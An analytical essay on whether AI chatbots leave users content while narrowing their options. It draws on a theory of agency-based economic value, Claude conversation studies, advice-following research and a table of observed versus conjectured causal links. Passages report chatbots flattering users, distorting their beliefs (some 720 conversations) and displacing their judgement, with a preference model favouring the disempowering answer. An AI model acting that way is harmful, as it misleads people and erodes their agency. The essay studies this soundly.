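Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, suggests how to judge an economy in which AI does much of the valuable mental work. Ruan warns that such systems could become very good at satisfying wants that they helped to create or narrow, and therefore counts people's agency as part of economic value. Ruan asks whether people have meaningful options, understand the consequences, can refuse or leave, and can still change what they are trying to achieve. Ruan treats basic agency as a minimum, so even a large gain in convenience can't make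 up for falling below it.

These conditions are easier to meet on paper than in practice. Any Claude user can close the window, but someone who has no one else to talk to may have no real way to leave, so a test of exit has to cover where the person could go. It is even harder to test whether people can revise their ends. A citizen who has never thought of standing for the council can still come to want to, so asking whether she wants to now would tell us little. We would learn more by seeing whether people who start wanting something the system doesn't offer can find others who want it and get the system changed. Ruan states the theory in words and leaves measurement for later work, so we can't yet use it to judge whether a particular economy meets the conditions.

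### People who are glad to delegate

A sceptic might reply that most of this describes people sensibly getting help. We hand over decisions to doctors, accountants and friends with better taste, and are often glad we did. Someone who lets a chatbot write a complaint to her landlord may have better things to do with her time. On this view, users rate these conversations highly because they found them helpful.

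Sharma and colleagues accept much of this. They say that neither deferring to someone nor losing a skill is disempowering in itself. Few people can navigate by the stars now that they have satellite navigation, for example, and most are no worse off. They also acknowledge that the ratings may reflect a lasting human wish to defer.

Some of the researchers' own examples support the sceptic. In one invented prompt, a user has a report due, hasn't eaten by 1 p.m., can't think straight and asks the chatbot to decide for them. One answer tells them to stop and eat immediately. The other also recommends eating, but reminds them that they know their own situation best and asks what sounds doable. The researchers classify the first answer as supporting disempowerment and the second as avoiding it. Anthropic's preference model scored the first answer much higher, and many tired, hungry people would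 also prefer it.

The rarity of regret also seems to support the sceptic. About 13,000 conversations in the December sample had moderate or severe potential for outsourced actions, and about 270 conversations, equal to roughly 2% of that number, showed signs that someone had acted against their values. This is probably an underestimate, since a person who regrets sending a message may never tell the chatbot. But even if the true rate were ten times as high, four in five of these users would have no such regret.

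The reply is much weaker for false beliefs. A person can reasonably ask someone else to write her letters, but not to mislead her about whether her neighbours are spying on her. If she approves of the conversation, it is because she thinks what she heard is true. Signs of actual distortion were also more common here. They appeared in about 720 conversations, roughly 10% of the number with moderate or severe potential for distortion (some 7,200). Most of these users still held the belief when the conversation ended.

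Delegation may also bring less benefit than people expect. Luettgau and colleagues reported their main finding in the title of a 2025 paper, *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being*. This suggests that people's readiness to take advice is a poor measure of how much good it does them. It isn't evidence of harm, and advice can be worth having for other reasons.

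Whether someone can go back to making a decision themselves is a better sign of reasonable delegation than whether they are pleased. If Leo lets an assistant choose his evening courses for three years, he has lost little as long as he can still find the college's list and choose for himself. If he no longer knows what he enjoys, or the college accepts bookings only from assistants, he has lost something even if every course was excellent. The same person can delegate sensibly in one part of life and not in another, and a thumbs-up does not distinguish between the two.

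### Which links researchers have observed

A chatbot can narrow someone's options and leave them content only if several things happen in sequence. Researchers have observed some of these steps, but usually in different people and over short periods.

| Link | Status | Evidence or gap |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots sometimes displace a person's judgement | Observed | Signs in a small share of Claude conversations; changed judgements in the flattery experiments |
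| People approve of this at the time | Observed | Claude ratings and the flattery experiments, though the critical chatbot was a harsh comparison |
| Regular use makes people want a chatbot more without benefiting from it | Observed in one trial | Four weeks, with one underlying model |
| Training on approval makes chatbots more disempowering | Plausible, but not observed here | One preference model neither increased nor reduced such answers by much |
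| People who rely on chatbots end up with fewer friends, skills or other options | Conjecture | None of these studies measured options before and after |
| They stop wanting those options because they have lost them | Conjecture for chatbots | Experiments on bans found related changes of attitude, but in other settings |
| A whole society becomes content with less influence | Conjecture | Argument only |

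A liking for chatbots would be an adaptive preference if relying on them reduced people's options and people then stopped wanting the options they had lost. Researchers could test both steps in a trial lasting a year or more. At the start, they would record whom each participant could turn to for help, and what that person could do unaided and hoped to do. They would then give a chatbot to a randomly chosen half of the participants. If that group ended the trial with fewer people to turn to, the researchers could help them rebuild some of those contacts and see whether they were glad to have them back.
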